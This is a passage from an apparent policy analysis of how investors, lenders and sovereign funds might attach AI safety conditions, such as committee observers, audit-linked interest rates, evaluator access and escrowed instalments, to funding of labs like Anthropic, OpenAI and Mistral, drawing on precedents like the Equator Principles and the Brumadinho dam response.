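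ASML's position at Mistral dealt with strategy rather than safety and fell well short of control. But it gave ASML a regular opportunity to speak about technology, which no foreign fund is known to have at OpenAI or Anthropic. ASML led the funding round, signed a long-term agreement to use Mistral's models, and got about 11% of the company for roughly $1.5 billion. At Anthropic's valuation in May, the same sum would have bought less than 0.2% of Anthropic.

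This is much harder at a larger lab. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder, Amazon Among Biggest Backers*. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so an investor would have to persuade a non-profit board that it cannot elect. A middle power could probably get a seat at Mistral for less money, but it would not learn from the committee's papers there what OpenAI or Anthropic was building.

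A lab could agree to a committee observer and still keep her from learning much. Committees commonly ask observers to leave while they take legal advice, and managers can settle a question before the meeting.

Observer rights usually end when a company lists, but a right written into the company's charter would survive the listing. Anthropic could create a single share whose only power was to appoint an observer to its safety and risk committee, modeled on the Class T and Class F shares in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic would need a strong reason to offer such a share now, since it can sell ordinary shares without doing so.

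### A loan whose price depends on an audit

Banks have linked interest rates to outside ratings since at least 2017, when ING and 15 other banks gave the Dutch company Philips a €1 billion credit line. The rate depended on a research firm's assessment of Philips's sustainability. An AI lab's lenders could tie the interest rate to a yearly safety audit. The lenders and the lab would have to agree on the auditor, the standard and how much the result could change the rate.

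The adjustment on such loans is usually small. If a good audit cut the rate on OpenAI's $4 billion credit line by 0.1 percentage points, OpenAI would save at most $4 million a year. It takes in that much from customers in less than an hour, so the saving would not lead a manager to change a release date.

Anthropic has accepted a much larger penalty from Broadcom. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that the notes covering Anthropic's chip rent carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the extra four points would add $400 million a year in interest. The trigger is commercial, but a contract could attach the same penalty to a failed audit or a refusal to hold one.

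A higher rate also lets the lab pay to be careless. It could repay the loan early, as SoftBank did with its bridge loan, or leave a credit line unused. Lenders can negotiate such terms with a listed company as easily as with a private one, though Anthropic has less need to borrow now that it has raised $117 billion.

### What happened when banks added conditions

Japan's banks have long experience with non-financial conditions on loans. In 2003, ten banks launched the Equator Principles, voluntary standards for environmental and social risk in project loans. Mizuho joined that year, and the main banks of the MUFG and SMBC groups had joined by early 2006.

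Under the Principles, a bank sorts each project by the harm it might do. For the riskiest projects, the borrower must assess the harm, consult the people affected and write a plan to reduce it. An independent consultant reviews the work. The borrower then promises in the loan contract to follow the plan, and the consultant monitors compliance while the loan is outstanding. A bank that wanted outside evaluators at a lab could use nearly the same steps.

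The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States tested the Principles in 2016 and 2017. Seventeen banks, most of which had signed the Principles, lent $2.5 billion for it. Mizuho and MUFG's main bank were among the lead lenders. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that nobody had properly consulted it. But the Principles treated the United States as a country whose own laws gave enough protection, so the banks could rely largely on American permits. ING, BNP Paribas and the Norwegian bank DNB sold their parts of the loan, but the pipeline still opened in June 2017. The banks later revised the Principles to require closer checks in rich countries too.

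Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam's *Banking on the Equator* (2007) found that banks that adopted the Equator Principles had stronger social and environmental policies than those that did not. Shareholders did not react badly to news of adoption, and the paper concluded that banks used it to signal responsible conduct. Gabriela Contreras, Jaap Bos and Stefanie Kleimeier's *Self-regulation in Sustainable Finance* (2019) found that banks were more likely to join if they had already lent alongside members. An AI safety standard might spread between lending groups in the same way. Neither study measured whether the projects did less harm, and outsiders would struggle to find out, because banks publish far more about how they classify projects than about what happened at each site.

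For data centres, the Principles cover matters such as water, power and effects on neighbours, not what the computers do. Adding AI safety terms would also be difficult because the bank lends to the site company, which cannot open OpenAI's models to evaluators. The bank would have to make the site company put an access clause in OpenAI's lease. That might be possible at SB Energy's sites, where OpenAI is the direct tenant. At Vantage's sites, Oracle would have to pass the clause on in its own contract with OpenAI.

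OpenAI could respond by choosing sites financed by other lenders. JPMorgan, which led the Vantage financing with MUFG, left the Equator Principles in 2024, as did Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. If three Japanese banks insisted on a safety clause, they might lose the business to American banks that didn't.

### Funds that act together

An agreement among funds could cover how they vote, what they buy or what they ask. Voting together is the least promising of these at Anthropic because the founders hold a majority of the general vote. Rijo also describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

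American law also makes joint voting cumbersome. Investors who agree to act together count as a single holder and must file a public report once together they own more than 5% of a class of voting shares. GIC appears to own about 2.4% of Anthropic's Class A stock, so it would have to file if it agreed to act with two funds of its size. SEC staff said in 2025 that investors who press managers by threatening to vote against directors may lose the right to use the shorter form for passive holders. CFIUS can also consider arrangements among foreign investors to act together when it decides whether they have control.

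An agreement to buy only on certain terms would put more pressure on a lab while it is private. But Anthropic has more than 300 investors, according to a count cited in Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN, GOOGL Take On Greater AI Risk-Reward, As Marquee Investors See Windfall* lists reported sums for some of them, and the seven largest financial investors on that list put in about $24 billion in total, or 17% of what Anthropic had raised before its prospectus. Only one of the seven, GIC, is from outside the United States. A coalition of middle-power funds would therefore need American venture firms to join, and these firms answer to clients who mostly want growth.

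Investors have had more success when they asked for information after a disaster. In January 2019 a mining-waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, lost about a quarter of its market value on the next trading day. The Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's state pension funds then led a group of investors that asked more than 700 companies to publish details of their dams. Most of the largest miners answered. Investors later helped sponsor a global standard, published in August 2020, that requires independent reviews of dams.

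The mining group had no veto or special shares, but its request was inexpensive to meet, and every shareholder had just seen the damage a failure could do. Funds could prepare a similar request for AI labs now, ready for the first serious accident. However, the worst AI accidents might not leave time to try again.

### Undercutting, waivers and trustees

Critics of these terms expect other investors to undercut them. If GIC asks for evaluators and Coatue doesn't, they argue, the lab will take Coatue's money. A lead investor can reduce the problem by putting the term in the documents that the whole round signs, so that anyone undercutting it must also replace the lead. GIC led one Anthropic round and could have tried this. Investors also have more leverage when a lab is struggling to fill a round, as OpenAI's difficulty in finding its last $9 billion suggests.

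Investing early would help even more. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, of $124 million, and investors who backed the company for its safety research dominated the early funding, according to Singh. One investor could have a lot of influence in a round of that size, whereas by 2026 even $4.5 billion bought about 1%. A middle power that wants terms at the next important lab would do better to ask while the lab is still small, though it would have to invest in several companies to have a good chance of including that lab.

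Waivers are the more serious weakness, because an investor that profits when the lab spends its money has a strong reason to waive a condition that delays the spending. Google and AMD bought shares at Anthropic's listing with $12.5 billion that had been conditional. AMD paid its part before the first gigawatt of its chips was due to go into use. Both companies wanted the shares, so they lost little by dropping the conditions.

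A contract can make waivers harder to grant. The investor could put the last instalment in escrow, where a neutral agent holds the money and pays it out only when the evaluators confirm in writing that they had access. A waiver could also require the consent of somebody with no shares in the lab. The lab might refuse such rigid terms, and the investor might dislike giving up control of its own money.

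Publishing a safety condition would help outsiders notice if it were waived. In Anthropic's contracts, the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the capacity units tied to Amazon's are redacted, because American rules let a company omit terms that are confidential and not material. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic met a target or its supplier relaxed it. Governments could not rely much on a safety condition redacted in the same way.

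Fund trustees may refuse to ask for such a condition because their duty is to earn returns, but a small reduction in accident risk could justify it financially. GIC's stake, roughly 1.4% of Anthropic, was worth about $15 billion at the listing price. If evaluators delayed a release and cost the company $1 billion, GIC's share of the loss would be about $14 million. An accident that halved Anthropic's value would cost GIC $7.5 billion. The condition would therefore pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an accident by about 0.2 percentage points.

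Insisting on safety terms is riskier for a fund if the lab might turn it away. Had GIC insisted on evaluators and lost its place in the rounds, it would have missed a paper gain of about $10 billion and had to justify that to Singapore's government. A fund in this position can safely insist only on terms that place almost no burden on the lab, such as copies of the incident reports the lab already sends to California. It could ask for more demanding terms without making them a condition of investing, but the lab could decline.
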